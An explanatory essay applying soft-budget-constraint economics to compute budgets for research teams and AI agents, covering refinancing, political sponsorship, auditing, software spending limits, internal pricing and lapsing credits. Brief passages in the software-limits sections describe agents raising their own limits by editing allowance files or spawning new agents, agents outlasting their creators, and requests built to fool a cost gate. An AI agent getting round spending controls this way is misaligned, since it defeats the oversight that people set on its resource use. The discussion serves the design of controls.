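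A centre that stops failing projects may go on doing worse if units cannot tell which of their projects are poor. Suppose that a team knows only that 60 per cent of projects like its own succeed in one period. Even if it is sure that the centre will stop a failing project, it expects to gain 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it submits. The threat deters no teams, and the centre is left with 0.20. It is plausible that a team knows more than the centre about a project's prospects when it wants to extend a method it has used for years. This is less plausible in a first attempt at something new, where the team may be as surprised as the centre. In that case the centre must still choose at the end of the first period whether to keep paying, but it can't improve the pool of projects by promising to refuse.

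Deterrence also requires that a unit lose enough when the centre stops its project. If a team loses only 0.1, it submits poor projects once σ reaches one in six. Dewatripont and Maskin note that if an entrepreneur gains something even from a project that the bank stops, she will apply no matter what the bank threatens. This may be true of an agent that loses nothing by writing a proposal and keeps no record of failure, though the person who runs the agent may still have something to lose if the centre remembers who submitted past failures.

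### Centres that want soft budgets

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reject the assumption that governments would rather refuse to pay. They argue that politicians keep inefficient state firms going because the inefficiency wins them support. Extra workers in a state firm often earn more than they could elsewhere, and they may vote for whoever gave them the job. The paper reports that in Greece all employees of public enterprises were replaced when the opposition won an election, and that a state-owned steel company near Naples had put people on the payroll of plants that never produced anything.

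In such a case, the politician knew beforehand that the firm would waste money and preferred it that way, and he breaks no promise by helping it. He would not want a binding commitment to refuse help, because the help buys something he wants.

Shleifer and Vishny model a politician who wants a firm to employ *L* people it doesn't need, at a wage of *w* each. He can give the firm a transfer *t* to persuade its manager. If private owners hold a share α of the firm and the treasury holds the rest, the net cost to the treasury is

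*T* = α*t* + (1 − α)*wL*.

Suppose the unneeded workers cost $30 million a year. In a firm that the state owns entirely, α is 0 and the treasury bears the $30 million as lower profits, whatever the transfer. In a private firm, α is 1 and the owners bear the cost, so the politician has to offer them a transfer of about $30 million, unless he can put pressure on them in some other way. The treasury loses the same amount in both cases. But *A Theory of Privatisation* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1996) argues that politicians find it harder to sustain subsidies to private firms than to waste the profits of state firms, and that privatization therefore reduces waste.

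Executives in a company compete for influence and need allies, much as politicians need voters. An executive may want a model ready for a public demonstration, or a large research group's backing in a dispute over strategy. A top-up for that group is a visible subsidy, and other teams may complain about it. A generous budget that leaves room for the executive's project is easier to defend because the group doesn't overrun it. Under the political account, an auditor therefore has another reason to examine budgets as well as bailouts.

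In the 1994 model, bribes usually promote restructuring, because a manager can pay the politician to accept a more efficient firm. Shleifer and Vishny do not recommend bribery, and they trace the corruption to politicians' excessive control over firms.

Their strongest evidence against explanations based on hidden information is that many of the failures were well known. Politicians could see which British coal mines were inefficient and still did not close them. Also, if the government's only problem were that it could not observe effort, it could offer managers contracts that rewarded good results, but state firms seldom used such contracts. In French Africa, where some did, politicians often cancelled them once managers began to lay people off, and ordered a return to the old policies.

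Shleifer and Vishny aim this criticism at other models of government, in which a benevolent politician lacks information about costs. It applies only partly to Dewatripont and Maskin, because their bank knows how bad a project is when it pays the second time. But their bank would never make the *first* payment to a project it knew was poor, whereas the coal mines received money year after year. Shleifer and Vishny also concede that hidden information is plausible for new and uncertain investments such as research and development. A long training run is that sort of investment. Answering customers' questions with a finished model is more like mining coal, since the centre has months of figures and can compare the cost per answer across teams. The commitment problem is therefore a better first guess when research overruns, while politics is a better one when the overrun is in a routine service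 that everybody knows is wasteful.

Dewatripont and Maskin's model shows that budgets can be soft even without politics, though they do not deny that politics matters. Neither paper measures how often each cause makes budgets soft.

### Telling the accounts apart

An auditor can begin with what the centre knew when it first approved the project. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the project looks worthwhile at that point, and the centre learns of its problems only later. If reviewers warned before approval that the project would lose money, the centre can't blame hidden information. A fifth extension is also suspicious, even if one more payment always seemed enough to finish the project. By then the centre can compare four earlier forecasts with what happened, and it has to explain why it believed the fifth.

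The pattern of payments across many projects is more informative than a single payment. If the centre pays only to recover its investment, it should pay when finishing gains more than stopping and refuse otherwise, whoever the sponsor is. If it pays for political reasons, the sponsor's identity should matter more. Suppose a centre has records of 40 overruns, each with an estimate of the gains from finishing and from stopping that somebody outside the unit wrote before the decision.

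| Estimate before the decision | Centre paid when an executive sponsored the project | Centre paid when no executive did |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing gains more than stopping | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stopping gains more than finishing | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This centre paid for 27 of the 40 overruns. When finishing a project would gain more than stopping it, the centre almost always paid, with or without a sponsor, as Dewatripont and Maskin would predict. When stopping would gain more, it paid for eight sponsored projects and only one unsponsored project. The wish to recover an investment cannot explain those eight. The centre seems to be influenced both by that wish and by the executives who sponsor projects, so a rule that helped it resist the first would still leave it to deal with the executives.

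The auditor should check two other explanations before accusing anyone. Executives may sponsor projects that many units depend on, so the estimates have to include the harm that stopping a project would do to other units. The executives may also know something the estimator doesn't, such as a customer's plans. If so, the sponsored projects should turn out better than estimated, which the centre can check a year later.

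A change of personnel can separate reputation from the other motives. If a new department head takes over ten troubled projects and soon stops six that her predecessor had kept alive, and their prospects have not changed, the predecessor was probably protecting his reputation. If she keeps all ten, the evidence is less conclusive, because she may have been told to keep them or may have allies of her own to please. If the motive is political, the payments should follow the sponsor. One project might lose support when an executive leaves, and a different one gain it when another executive arrives, much as Greek jobs changed hands after an election.

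The centre's attitude to binding rules provides further evidence. A centre with a commitment problem would welcome such a rule, at least before the next overrun. One that wants soft budgets will oppose the rule, or accept it and then make exceptions for particular projects. But some centres oppose binding rules because they expect faults and surprises that no rule could anticipate, so the exceptions a centre has made are a better guide than its arguments about flexibility.

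The chips that the speech team left idle in the fourth quarter cost 11,500 credits, more than a third of the help it received. Paying for idle chips did nothing to finish a model, so the wish to recover an investment can explain only part of the help. The auditor should ask the department head when he learned about the idle time. If he knew before he approved the second advance, he may have cared more about the team's goodwill than about the compute, or he may not have wanted his superiors to ask what had become of the first advance.

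## Making a refusal to pay credible

Announcing an end to bailouts changes little unless the centre also changes what it gains from a bailout or its ability to provide one. Several post-socialist governments cut subsidies to firms but then let the same firms leave taxes unpaid, because the governments still had reasons to keep them operating. In the refinancing model, a second grant of 1 to a poor project returns 1.6, a gain of 0.6, while stopping the project recovers only 0.3. An announcement changes neither figure, so a unit that can work out these payoffs has no reason to believe it.

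A centre with many units can sometimes make its refusals credible just by refusing, but the benefit may take a long time to arrive. The centre nets 0.32 per potential project with soft budgets, 0.20 if it refuses and units don't yet believe it, and 0.48 once they do. Suppose its units could propose ten projects a quarter and take four quarters to be convinced. Compared with soft budgets, the centre loses 1.2 in each of those quarters, 4.8 in all, and then gains 1.6 a quarter, so it breaks even at the end of the seventh quarter. A department head who expects to change jobs within a year would bear the losses and leave the gains to a successor. A single exception in the third quarter might also restart the wait.

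### Raising the value of a stopped project

The simplest number to change is the stopping value. If the centre could recover 0.7 from a poor project instead of 0.3, it would gain more by stopping than the 0.6 it gains by paying again. It would then refuse out of self-interest, and units that understood this would not submit their poor projects.

A team can raise a training run's stopping value by saving its work in a form that other people can use, such as cleaned data, test results, partly trained models and notes on what failed. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) notes that ending an agent can destroy its learned strategies, task knowledge and unfinished plans, and calls for ways to save this state and move agents between settings. A centre that can't do either has to choose between paying again and losing nearly everything.

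Saving work takes compute on every project, including the good ones that never need it. If it uses a fraction *k* of each grant and deters all the poor projects, the centre nets 0.6(0.8 − *k*) per potential project. This is more than the 0.32 it gets under soft budgets if *k* is below about 0.27, or 2,700 of the 10,000 chip-hours in a grant. Few teams would need nearly that much to keep their files in order.

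Unlike a bare refusal, this device can help even when it deters nobody. If units cannot tell which of their projects are poor, they submit them all, and the centre stops the failures at a loss of 0.3 each. It nets 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36 per project, which is slightly better than paying for everything as long as saving the work costs less than 0.04 per project. A centre that doubts whether threats will influence its teams could reasonably start with this device.

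The figure of 0.7 has to reflect what the work is worth to someone outside the team. A half-trained model may be valuable only to the team that made it, in which case the centre can recover its value only by funding that team again. A saved model also makes it easy to pause a project and ask for more compute next quarter. If nobody outside the team opens the saved files, the true stopping value is probably still close to 0.3 and the refusal is no more credible than before.

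Being too kind to the team could also weaken the threat to stop a project, which deters a unit only if the unit would lose by it. Praise for well-organized data could shrink that loss or even turn it into a gain. The centre could reward good records on every project, finished or not, so that a team gains nothing extra by starting one it expects to fail.

### Keeping better projects waiting

The centre gives up more by making a second grant when other projects have a better use for the hours. Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland applied the refinancing model to banks in the late 1990s. They considered a lender that must choose between an old borrower and a new one. The lender's threat to stop funding the old borrower becomes credible if the new projects are good enough.

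How good they have to be follows from the example. Let *q* be the share of new projects that are good. A good one nets 0.8, and a poor one loses 0.4 because the centre will pay for it twice. If the centre can recover nothing from the old project, it prefers a new one when

0.8*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.6,

which requires *q* to be above 83 per cent. That is a demanding condition for a research organization, where many ideas fail. It is easier to meet when the old project has some stopping value, because the centre collects that value and funds the new project as well. With a stopping value of 0.3, the required share falls to 58 per cent.

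In the example, 60 per cent of potential projects are good, so a centre with a full waiting list would slightly prefer stopping the old project to refinancing it. It would get 0.3 from the old project and expect 0.32 from a new one, for a total of 0.62, while refinancing would yield 0.6. The margin of 0.02 is too small to rely on, because the centre can only guess at the quality of projects it hasn't funded.

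Units' beliefs also matter because they change which projects are waiting. If units are sure that the centre will refuse, only good projects join the queue. Each is worth 0.8, so stopping the old project yields a total of 1.1, compared with 0.6 from refinancing it. If units doubt the centre, poor projects still join. Even if the centre meant to stop those as well, it would expect only 0.20 from a new project. Stopping the old project would then yield a total of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from refinancing it. The same centre with the same chips could settle into either pattern, so a period of strictness may be worth the losses it causes if it moves the centre from refinancing to refusing.

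This works only if good projects have to wait, which is a real drawback. The 10,000-hour reserve in the nine-unit example is exactly enough for one second grant, so it can remove the competition that would have made a refusal credible. The centre needs some reserve for hardware faults, but it could promise whatever is left by mid-month to the next new project in the queue. The length of the queue is a poor guide to the value of the work in it, because a price that is too low attracts low-value requests.

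A queue also has no effect if the person who grants extensions never looks at it. Some organizations review new proposals in a formal round but handle extensions by e-mail, so the two are never compared. The centre can rank both kinds of request in the same meeting. If extensions take a rising share of compute hours while new proposals with better estimates wait, the queue isn't limiting extensions.

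### Dividing the funders

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy, splitting lending between banks that cannot see each other's monitoring, works through the effort that a funder's experts put into a failing project. Suppose success pays 4, the chance of success is *a*, and the experts' effort costs 2.5*a*². A sole funder then maximises

4*a* − 2.5*a*².

The best choice is *a* = 0.8, which gives the familiar return on a poor project, 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. Since this exceeds the 1.3 at which the centre is indifferent, a sole funder pays again.

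Now suppose the first funder has spent everything it had and an outside funder must provide the second grant. In return, the outsider wants an amount *P* if the project succeeds. The first funder's experts still do the work, but for a prize of 4 − *P* instead of 4. They choose *a* = (4 − *P*)/5, so the outsider expects to get back *P*(4 − *P*)/5.

| Outside funder's claim on a success | Chance of success the experts choose | Repayment the outside funder expects |
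|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

No claim would return, on average, the 1 that the outsider would provide. A claim of 1.25 would do so if the experts could commit to a 0.8 chance of success, but the outsider can't observe their effort and knows that with this claim outstanding they would aim for only a 0.55 chance. So nobody provides the second grant, the project stops, and a unit that foresees this doesn't propose the project.

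In an organization that uses compute, one office could award first grants and supply the experts, while another awards second grants from its own hours and gets credit for the models it helps to finish. The arrangement is easy to undo. If both offices report to an executive who can see their work and move hours between them, that executive faces the original choice between 0.6 and 0.3. The arrangement also fails if the first office keeps some hours in reserve. With 0.4 of the second grant in hand, it needs only 0.6 from outside, which it can obtain for a claim of 1. Its experts then aim for a 0.6 chance of success, and after contributing its 0.4 the office is 0.5 better off than if it had left with nothing. Stopping would give it only 0.3, so it continues.

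Divided funding can also prevent good slow projects. Suppose a slow project pays 4.6 if it succeeds. A sole funder would choose a 0.92 chance of success and net about 0.12 after both grants, so the project is worth funding from the start. With divided funders, the outsider needs a claim of about 1.76, the experts aim for a chance of only 0.57, and the first funder would turn the project down because it would lose 0.19 overall. Dewatripont and Maskin accept this drawback and conclude that decentralized lending puts too much weight on short-term returns. Divided funding therefore suits an organization whose projects should show results within one grant better than a laboratory that trains large models over many months.

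The arrangement needs watching in either case, because a unit refused by one funder can try another. The team that lent quota to the speech-recognition team in the earlier audit was already acting as a second funder. If rejected projects regularly reappear on another office's account, an auditor should conclude that the organization has increased the number of funders willing to rescue a project.

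### Units that nobody can replace

A refusal is hard to believe when the centre cannot do without the unit. In *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint* (1998), Ilya Segal traces some bailouts to monopoly. A monopolist's customers often gain more from its product than they pay for it, so a government may keep the firm open even when it makes a loss. The firm can exploit this by neglecting investments that would make it profitable, because a profitable firm gets no subsidy.

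In a simple example, an evaluation team tests every model before release, a service worth 3 to the other teams. Its budget of 1 is enough if it maintains its testing code, but it needs 2.2 if it neglects the code. Maintenance takes effort that the team values at 0.2. If the team neglects the code and its budget runs out with the tests unfinished, the centre will grant another 1.2 to avoid losing 3, even when it isn't mistaken about anything. The team saves 0.2 of effort, and the centre spends six times as much as a result.

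If a second team could finish the tests for 0.4, the centre would pay the evaluation team no more than that. The evaluation team would then lose its role if it overran by 1.2, so it would maintain the code if it valued the role at more than 0.2. Keeping the second team ready might take 0.3 a quarter in training and duplicated tools. The organization still gains overall, but only where neglect is this expensive. Keeping a substitute for every unit would be wasteful, and some specialised teams have no plausible substitute.

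An agent can also become difficult to replace less visibly, by accumulating context that exists nowhere else. Foster observes that this makes ending an agent costly, and that an agent may start others that outlast it. If the context is recorded in a form a fresh agent can read, the centre can replace an overspending agent without restarting the work. The same records raise the stopping value, so one investment supports both devices.

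A second team that has never done the evaluation team's work may not be able to replace it. The centre can test this by giving the second team a week of that work each quarter. If other teams protest that their releases would slip, the evaluation team is still irreplaceable and probably knows it. Repeated overruns by the evaluation team just before other teams' deadlines also suggest this.

### Handing budgets to departments

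Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland (1998), in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, study what happens when a central government leaves spending to local governments. Local governments compete to attract capital, partly by building roads and other infrastructure. Money spent on a failing firm can't be used to attract capital, so a bailout costs a local government more than it would have cost the central government.

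Departments that hold their own compute budgets may compete in a similar way, for engineers and for projects. Suppose a department could use 10,000 hours to give new researchers quick access to chips, and values this at 1.4 because it would draw good people from other departments. Refinancing a poor project with those hours would then gain only 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, while stopping it would recover 0.3, so the department stops the project. It would do the same whenever it valued the other use of the hours at more than 1.3.

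Part of that 1.4 is taken from other departments. If the researchers would have been just as productive where they were, the hours might earn only 1 for the organization as a whole. Qian and Roland find the same distortion in their model, where competition hardens budgets but leads local governments to spend too much on infrastructure. A centre that devolves budgets should expect some overspending on recruiting.

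The greater danger is that the departments' own budget limits become soft, as those of Sweden's municipalities and the Mongolian city of Darhan did when their central governments helped them. A department is also harder to refuse than a team, because when it runs out of compute, several teams have to stop at once, including some that kept within their budgets.

Shared reserves make this worse. Suppose three departments draw on a common reserve, and the centre refills it by taking an equal amount from each. A department that draws 1 for a poor project gives up only a third of that in the refill, so refinancing seems to gain it 1.6 − 0.33 = 1.27. Even when the better use is worth 1.4 an hour-block, the department would rather rescue the project from the reserve and keep its own hours for recruiting. All three departments can reason this way, and together they give up the full amount drawn.

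Qian and Roland favour leaving spending to local governments while a central authority controls the money supply, because local governments that can all obtain new money will use it for bailouts. A similar remedy for compute would have departments divide fixed quotas while a separate body, with no projects of its own, decides whether to buy chips or issue credits. If that body usually tops up whichever department has run out, the soft budget has only moved up one level, to the departments. The auditor can check for this by applying the earlier tests to departments, starting with whether their quotas grow after they overspend.

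### Limits that software enforces

These devices all work by changing what somebody would choose, but software can also cut an agent off when its allowance runs out. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents fell into a loop of asking for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. The system had no budget and nothing to make it stop, so no policy on bailouts could have helped.

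Their proposal is to attach a contract to each task, stating how many tokens, calls to outside services and seconds the agent may use. The contract also specifies what counts as success and what ends the work. A conservation rule covers groups of agents. For each resource, the total that all the agents consume may not exceed the group's budget:

Σ *c*ⱼ ≤ *B*,

where *c*ⱼ is what agent *j* uses and *B* is the budget. An agent that delegates work must supply the other agents' allowances out of its own, so a long chain of delegation cannot create new budget along the way. This is the discipline that a department with a refilled reserve lacks.

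The rule hardens the group's budget but not necessarily each agent's. Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, for coordination and unexpected costs, and return whatever an agent leaves unspent to a shared pool. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,000, three agents get 30,000 each. If the first finishes after 15,000 and the second uses all 30,000, the pool holds 25,000, including the reserve, and the third can use 55,000. The total is still 100,000, but 45 per cent of the third agent's tokens come from outside its own allocation.

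Ye and Tan see this as an advantage, because efficient agents "effectively subsidize" those that need more. They are right if the third agent needs more because its task turned out to be hard. But the subsidy becomes a bailout if agents learn to expect it. An agent that can read the pool's balance, or a record of earlier tasks, may treat 30,000 as an opening figure, and the first agent gains nothing by using less. When agents ask for their own budgets in Ye and Tan's scheme, a coordinator caps the requests to prevent over-claiming, but the cap applies only to the opening allocation, and the pool can supply more later. A centre could keep the pool's benefits by listing beforehand what it covers, such as repeating a step after a tool fails, and taking back the rest.

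Enforcement takes two forms. Prompts include the agent's remaining token budget, which the agent may ignore, and an outside monitor checks the agent's use after each action and halts it if it has gone over. The monitor can measure a model call's token use only when the call is complete, so it can prevent the next call but not the one in progress. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

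That trial was part of a test of the conservation rule on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents in sequence. Ye and Tan report no violations, but the rule they checked there was that the allowances handed out must not add up to more than the total. An agent could therefore exceed its own allowance by 40 per cent without this counting as a violation. A centre that wants to be sure of staying within the total has to leave room for the largest single call.

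Another of their tests compared agents with and without contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. With contracts, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent. The difference in success could be chance, but with 70 problems a moderate loss of quality would be hard to detect. The contracts allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and told the agents how much remained, while the other agents had up to six rounds and no such information. Average use was so far below 50,000 that the token limit itself can explain little of the reduction, which probably came mostly from fewer rounds and the prompts.

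### A gate compared with a penalty

Checking the budget before each action leaves less room to overshoot it. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a software gate that forecasts how many tokens an action will use, adds a margin for error, and allows the action only if the total fits within the remaining budget.

Besanson compares this gate with a penalty on cost, in a simulation where costs vary at random. Under the penalty, an action goes ahead if its value exceeds its cost multiplied by a penalty weight, λ. With a low λ, spending reached 1.7 times the budget. Even when λ was set so that average spending matched the budget, spending exceeded the budget in 91.5 per cent of runs. The gate prevented overspending in every run and used 99.9 per cent of the budget.

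The gate was almost bound to win this comparison, because it rejects whatever doesn't fit the budget and the test measures whether spending stayed within it. Its high use of the budget is more informative, since a cautious gate could have left much of it unused. The 91.5 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to other settings, because it depends on how this simulation generated costs. If a penalty's errors were symmetrical around the budget, it would overspend in about half the runs. The penalty also took no account of how much budget was left, whereas the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained could see their balance at every turn. The reason for the failure does apply elsewhere. A charge that produces the right spending on average doesn't ensure that spending stays within budget in any given month, as it must for a centre with a fixed stock of chips.

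A strict limit that provides that assurance also leaves work unfinished. When Besanson set the budget at a quarter of what agents would use without controls, the gate allowed 90 per cent of the steps they attempted, but the agents completed only 49 per cent of their tasks. In a replay of real requests to a commercial AI service, with half the usual tokens, 14 per cent of the request sequences were completed. The gate admits work in the order it arrives, so a trivial job can use compute that a valuable one needs later. The compute used on abandoned tasks is wasted unless somebody has saved the results, which is another reason to raise the stopping value before installing a strict limit.

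An applicant can also get past the gate by making a project look cheap. Besanson tested prompts that made a model write much more than the forecast assumed, and they cost 3.8 times the upper estimate. Requests that named a cheap model but ran on an expensive one cost 5 times as much. The gate admitted all of them. The software records the difference afterwards, so a centre can stop trusting whoever sent them, but only after the first overrun. These results come from simulations and recorded token counts, and Besanson has yet to run the planned trial with live agents.

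### Who can raise the limit

Whoever sets the software's budget can usually change it. In Besanson's design, a task that has exhausted its budget goes to a human reviewer or to a simpler fixed procedure. Foster wants an agent near its limit to simplify its approach, accept lower quality or "negotiate for additional resources". These are sensible ways to avoid an abrupt failure. But the reviewer who receives the request has the same reason to pay as a centre with no software, so a technical limit holds only if the person who can raise it refuses to.

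A spending limit still stops the work by default until someone decides to pay for more, and the log records who decided and when. Without a limit, the overrun continues until someone notices, which took five months at Amazon. A limit almost completely fixes overruns caused by neglect or by faults such as endless retries. It helps much less with a commitment problem, and it does not restrain an executive who wants the project to continue.

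The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Foster distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do, and a budget depends on the two matching. If an agent can edit the file that contains its allowance, or start a second agent with a new allowance, it can raise the limit that the software enforces, whether or not its instructions permit it.

Among people, the best holder of the authority to grant more compute is someone who would have to give something up to grant it, and the worst is the project's own sponsor. A department head who must take the 10,000 hours from another of his teams, where they would earn 1.4, has good reason to refuse. A reviewer with no stake in either project has little reason to refuse, because refusing prolongs the argument.

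The centre could also rule that nobody may raise a limit before the next quarter. This is the hardest possible budget, and it will sometimes be a mistake. Suppose a good project loses part of its work to a hardware fault and needs another 0.2 to produce its 1.8. Paying would gain 1.6 and stopping would recover 0.3, so refusing costs 1.3. Hard budgets gain the centre 0.16 per potential project, so this one refusal cancels the gain from about eight. An organization with frequent faults would lose more from the rule than it saved, unless it insured units against faults separately.

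The log shows how hard the limit is in practice. If the software stopped agents 40 times last quarter and people raised the allowance within the hour 38 of those times, the units have learned that a stop means a short delay. A strict limit on the speech-recognition team's agents might also have caused only a short delay, since the team's department head could have restarted them the same day from his reserve.

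## Setting an internal compute price that changes demand

A spending limit caps how much compute a unit uses, but the centre can't use it to decide whose work should run first. A price can sort jobs by value, because a unit that pays it won't buy chip hours that are worth less to it than they cost. This depends on the unit bearing the cost. If the centre covers nine-tenths of every bill, the price that balances supply and demand is ten times what it would be without the subsidy, but the same units get the same chips.

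### The clearing price when budgets are soft

Three units, each with the demand from the GPU example, share 1,200 GPU-hours. A unit with coverage share *c* requests (10 − (1 − *c*)*p*)/0.01 hours at a price of *p* dollars. The clearing price is the one at which the three requests add up to the supply:

3(10 − (1 − *c*)*p*)/0.01 = 1,200, so *p* = 6/(1 − *c*).

| Coverage share *c* | Clearing price | Unit's own cost per hour | Hours for each unit | Centre's share of the three bills |
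|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | $6 | 400 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $12 | $6 | 400 | $7,200 |
| 0.9 | $60 | $6 | 400 | $64,800 |
| 1 | None | $0 | 1,000 requested | No market price |

The price rises until the part each unit pays is back to $6. The centre pays the rest to itself, so at a coverage share of 0.9 it records $64,800 of book entries without reallocating any hours. With full coverage, the units request 3,000 hours at any price, so no price clears the market.

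Equal coverage can still cause waste when it is below 1, because the centre also uses the internal price to decide whether to add chips. *Incentive Engineering*, a paper on programs that bid for processor time, argues that in an open system with real currency, the internal price should on average reflect the outside cost of adding processors. If it were much higher, owners could profit by adding more. Suppose the centre can rent chips outside for $7 an hour. With hard budgets it would rent none, because the last hour is worth only $6. At a coverage share of 0.9, it sees an internal price of $60 and rents until the price falls to $7, which takes another 1,590 hours. Those hours cost about $11,100 and add about $5,300 of value.

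Unequal coverage lowers the value of the units' work even if the centre never buys a chip. If one unit has a coverage share of 0.9 and the other two have none, the market clears at about $8.57. The covered unit gets 914 hours and the others get 143 each. The covered unit's last hour is worth 86 cents to it, while the others go without hours worth more than $8 each. The total value of the work falls from $9,600 to about $7,600. The centre would have done better to abolish the price and give each unit 400 hours, although equal rations are ideal here only because the three units have identical work.

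### Issuing credits as the price rises

When units pay for compute in credits, the centre can issue more credits to cover their bills. If the three units get 2,400 credits each and spend them all on the 1,200 hours available, the price is 6 credits an hour and each unit can buy 400 hours. The units complain that this is too few, and the centre agrees to give each of them enough credits every month to buy 500 hours at the previous month's price. It issues 9,000 credits and the price rises to 7.5. The next month it issues 11,250 and the price rises to about 9.4. After a year of such increases, the price is about 87 credits and each unit still gets 400 hours.

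A top-up for just one unit does change the allocation. If the centre makes the same promise to one unit and leaves the others at 2,400 credits, the price settles at about 6.9. The favoured unit gets its 500 hours and the others get 350 each. Each of the others loses 50 hours even though nobody cut its budget. Units can check for this by tracking how many hours their budgets buy as well as how many credits they receive.

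If the centre holds the price down instead, extra credits lengthen the queue. At a fixed price of 6 credits an hour, units with 9,000 credits request 1,500 hours when only 1,200 are available. *Economic-Crisis in a Shortage Economy* (Osband, 1992) analysed a similar mistake in socialist economies, where reformers often relaxed wage controls without hardening firms' budgets or freeing consumer prices. Higher wages let workers buy more of some goods, but also tended to worsen shortages and cause waste and corruption. Beyond a certain point, economy-wide wage rises left workers worse off.

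A centre can avoid inflation by keeping the number of credits constant and returning spent credits to the units. If three units split the spent credits equally, each gets back a third of its own payments, which weakens the price much as a coverage share of one-third would. With a hundred units, this rebate is only 1%, which is too small to matter. The centre can remove the rebate entirely by dividing each unit's payments among the other units. If the centre adds chips, a constant supply of credits lets the price fall, so units learn that compute has become easier to get.

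### When a queue does less harm than a price

When budgets are soft, raising the price of underpriced chips may not be the right response to a long queue, although economists would normally advise the centre to do so. *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies* (Qian, 1994) models a consumer good that firms also use as an input, with a seller that can't separate firms from households. If the state bank can't commit to refusing failing projects, a high market-clearing price lowers welfare, because too many bad projects start and crowd out households' consumption.

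In the refinancing example, a shortage can keep bad projects out. A poor project needs a second grant of 10,000 hours, and the unit gains 0.5 if it finishes the project and loses 0.5 if it has to stop. At a market-clearing price, anyone who can pay can always buy hours. The centre pays, so the unit is sure to finish and submits the project.

If the centre sets a low price and allocates hours for second grants by lottery, the chance of being supplied, *s*, replaces the refinancing probability, and the unit expects to gain *s* − 0.5. When *s* is below one-half, the unit does not submit its poor project. The centre is just as willing to fund a second grant, but it may have no hours left, and the unit loses as much from a shortage as from a refusal. A shortage can therefore deter a poor project when a promise to refuse a second grant would not. Raising the price until demand no longer exceeds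 supply removes this deterrent and also drives out units with hard budgets, which correspond to the households in Qian's model.

The deterrent is crude, though, because it also blocks good projects. If units must also win the lottery for their first grant, with the same chance *r* each time, and lose 0.5 whenever they don't get the hours, a good project is worth starting when *r* is at least 0.5. A poor project has to win twice, so it is worth starting when *r*² is at least 0.5, or *r* is at least 0.71. Between those values, units start only good projects. But when *r* is 0.6, four in ten of the good projects get no hours, and when *r* is below 0.5, units stop proposing anything.

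The lottery also has to ignore whether a project is already half-finished. An official who can choose will give the hours to the half-finished project, because a second grant gains the centre 0.6. If units stop submitting poor projects, the shortage that deterred them may ease, and units will submit poor projects again as the chance of getting compute rises. The lottery therefore keeps deterring poor projects only if other work keeps the queue long.

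Qian's seller can't tell whether a customer is buying for a household or a factory, but the centre knows which unit submitted each compute job. It can therefore sell hours to units with hard budgets and ration hours to the rest, provided that units in one group can't pass hours to the other. The loan of quota to the speech-recognition team shows how easily that condition can fail. If it does fail, the centre should stop covering overruns before it frees the price, using one of the devices that make a refusal credible.

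### Credits that lapse

A hard budget caps a unit's spending, but it doesn't make the unit weigh the price of compute against its value if unspent credits lapse at the end of the month and can buy only compute. A unit with 2,400 credits will buy 400 hours at 6 credits an hour and 300 hours at 8, whether its last hour is worth $9 or 9 cents, because it would otherwise lose the credits. An employee with a monthly allowance for AI tools is in the same position if she can't keep what she doesn't use. Once she has used $900 of a $1,500 limit, using the remaining $600 costs her nothing.

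The waste is largest when a unit's needs vary. Suppose a unit's work with *x* hours of compute is worth 4*x* − 0.005*x*² dollars in a quiet month and 16*x* − 0.005*x*² in a busy one. With a price of 6 and credits that lapse, it uses 400 hours in each month. Its work is worth $800 in the quiet month and $5,600 in the busy one, or $6,400 in total. If the unit can carry its credits over, it uses nothing in the quiet month and 800 hours in the busy one, and its work is worth $9,600. This requires other units to be willing to use the hours it gives up in the quiet month and to give up hours in the busy one.

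Carry-over also has a drawback, because units can save credits but not unused chip-hours. If all three units save for two months and then spend everything before the same deadline, they bid 21,600 credits for 1,200 hours. The price reaches 18 credits per hour, each unit gets its usual 400 hours, and the chips have stood idle for two months. In practice, some low-value work would presumably have run at a low price during those months, but the savers' credits would still buy far less than they had planned.

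In *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) describe a compromise from two research systems. They wanted to reward people for leaving scarce machines to others, but not forever. Each account had a baseline amount of virtual currency, and every four hours a central bank took 5 per cent of any savings above it and shared the proceeds among all accounts. Ignoring the part that returns to the saver, a tax at that rate halves excess savings in a little over two days. This suits experiments that last a few hours, but a team saving for a training run next quarter would need its savings to shrink much more slowly.

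The rule for setting the next budget can cancel the benefit of carry-over. Suppose a unit saves 600 of its 2,400 monthly credits and the centre, seeing that it spent only 1,800, makes 1,800 its new monthly budget. The unit gains 600 credits once but loses 600 every month from then on, so by the second month of the new budget it has lost more than it saved. Its manager will remember this the next time she has credits left, so the centre has to base budgets on the work it wants done, not on past spending.

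Letting units spend credits on other things gives them a reason to economise on compute even in a steady month. If a unit can exchange each credit for a dollar of staff time or software, it stops buying compute when the next hour of compute is worth less to it than the price. At a price of 8 it buys 200 hours and spends the remaining 800 credits elsewhere. The unit also has a reason to spend an engineer's week on faster code, because it can use the savings to pay for the engineer.

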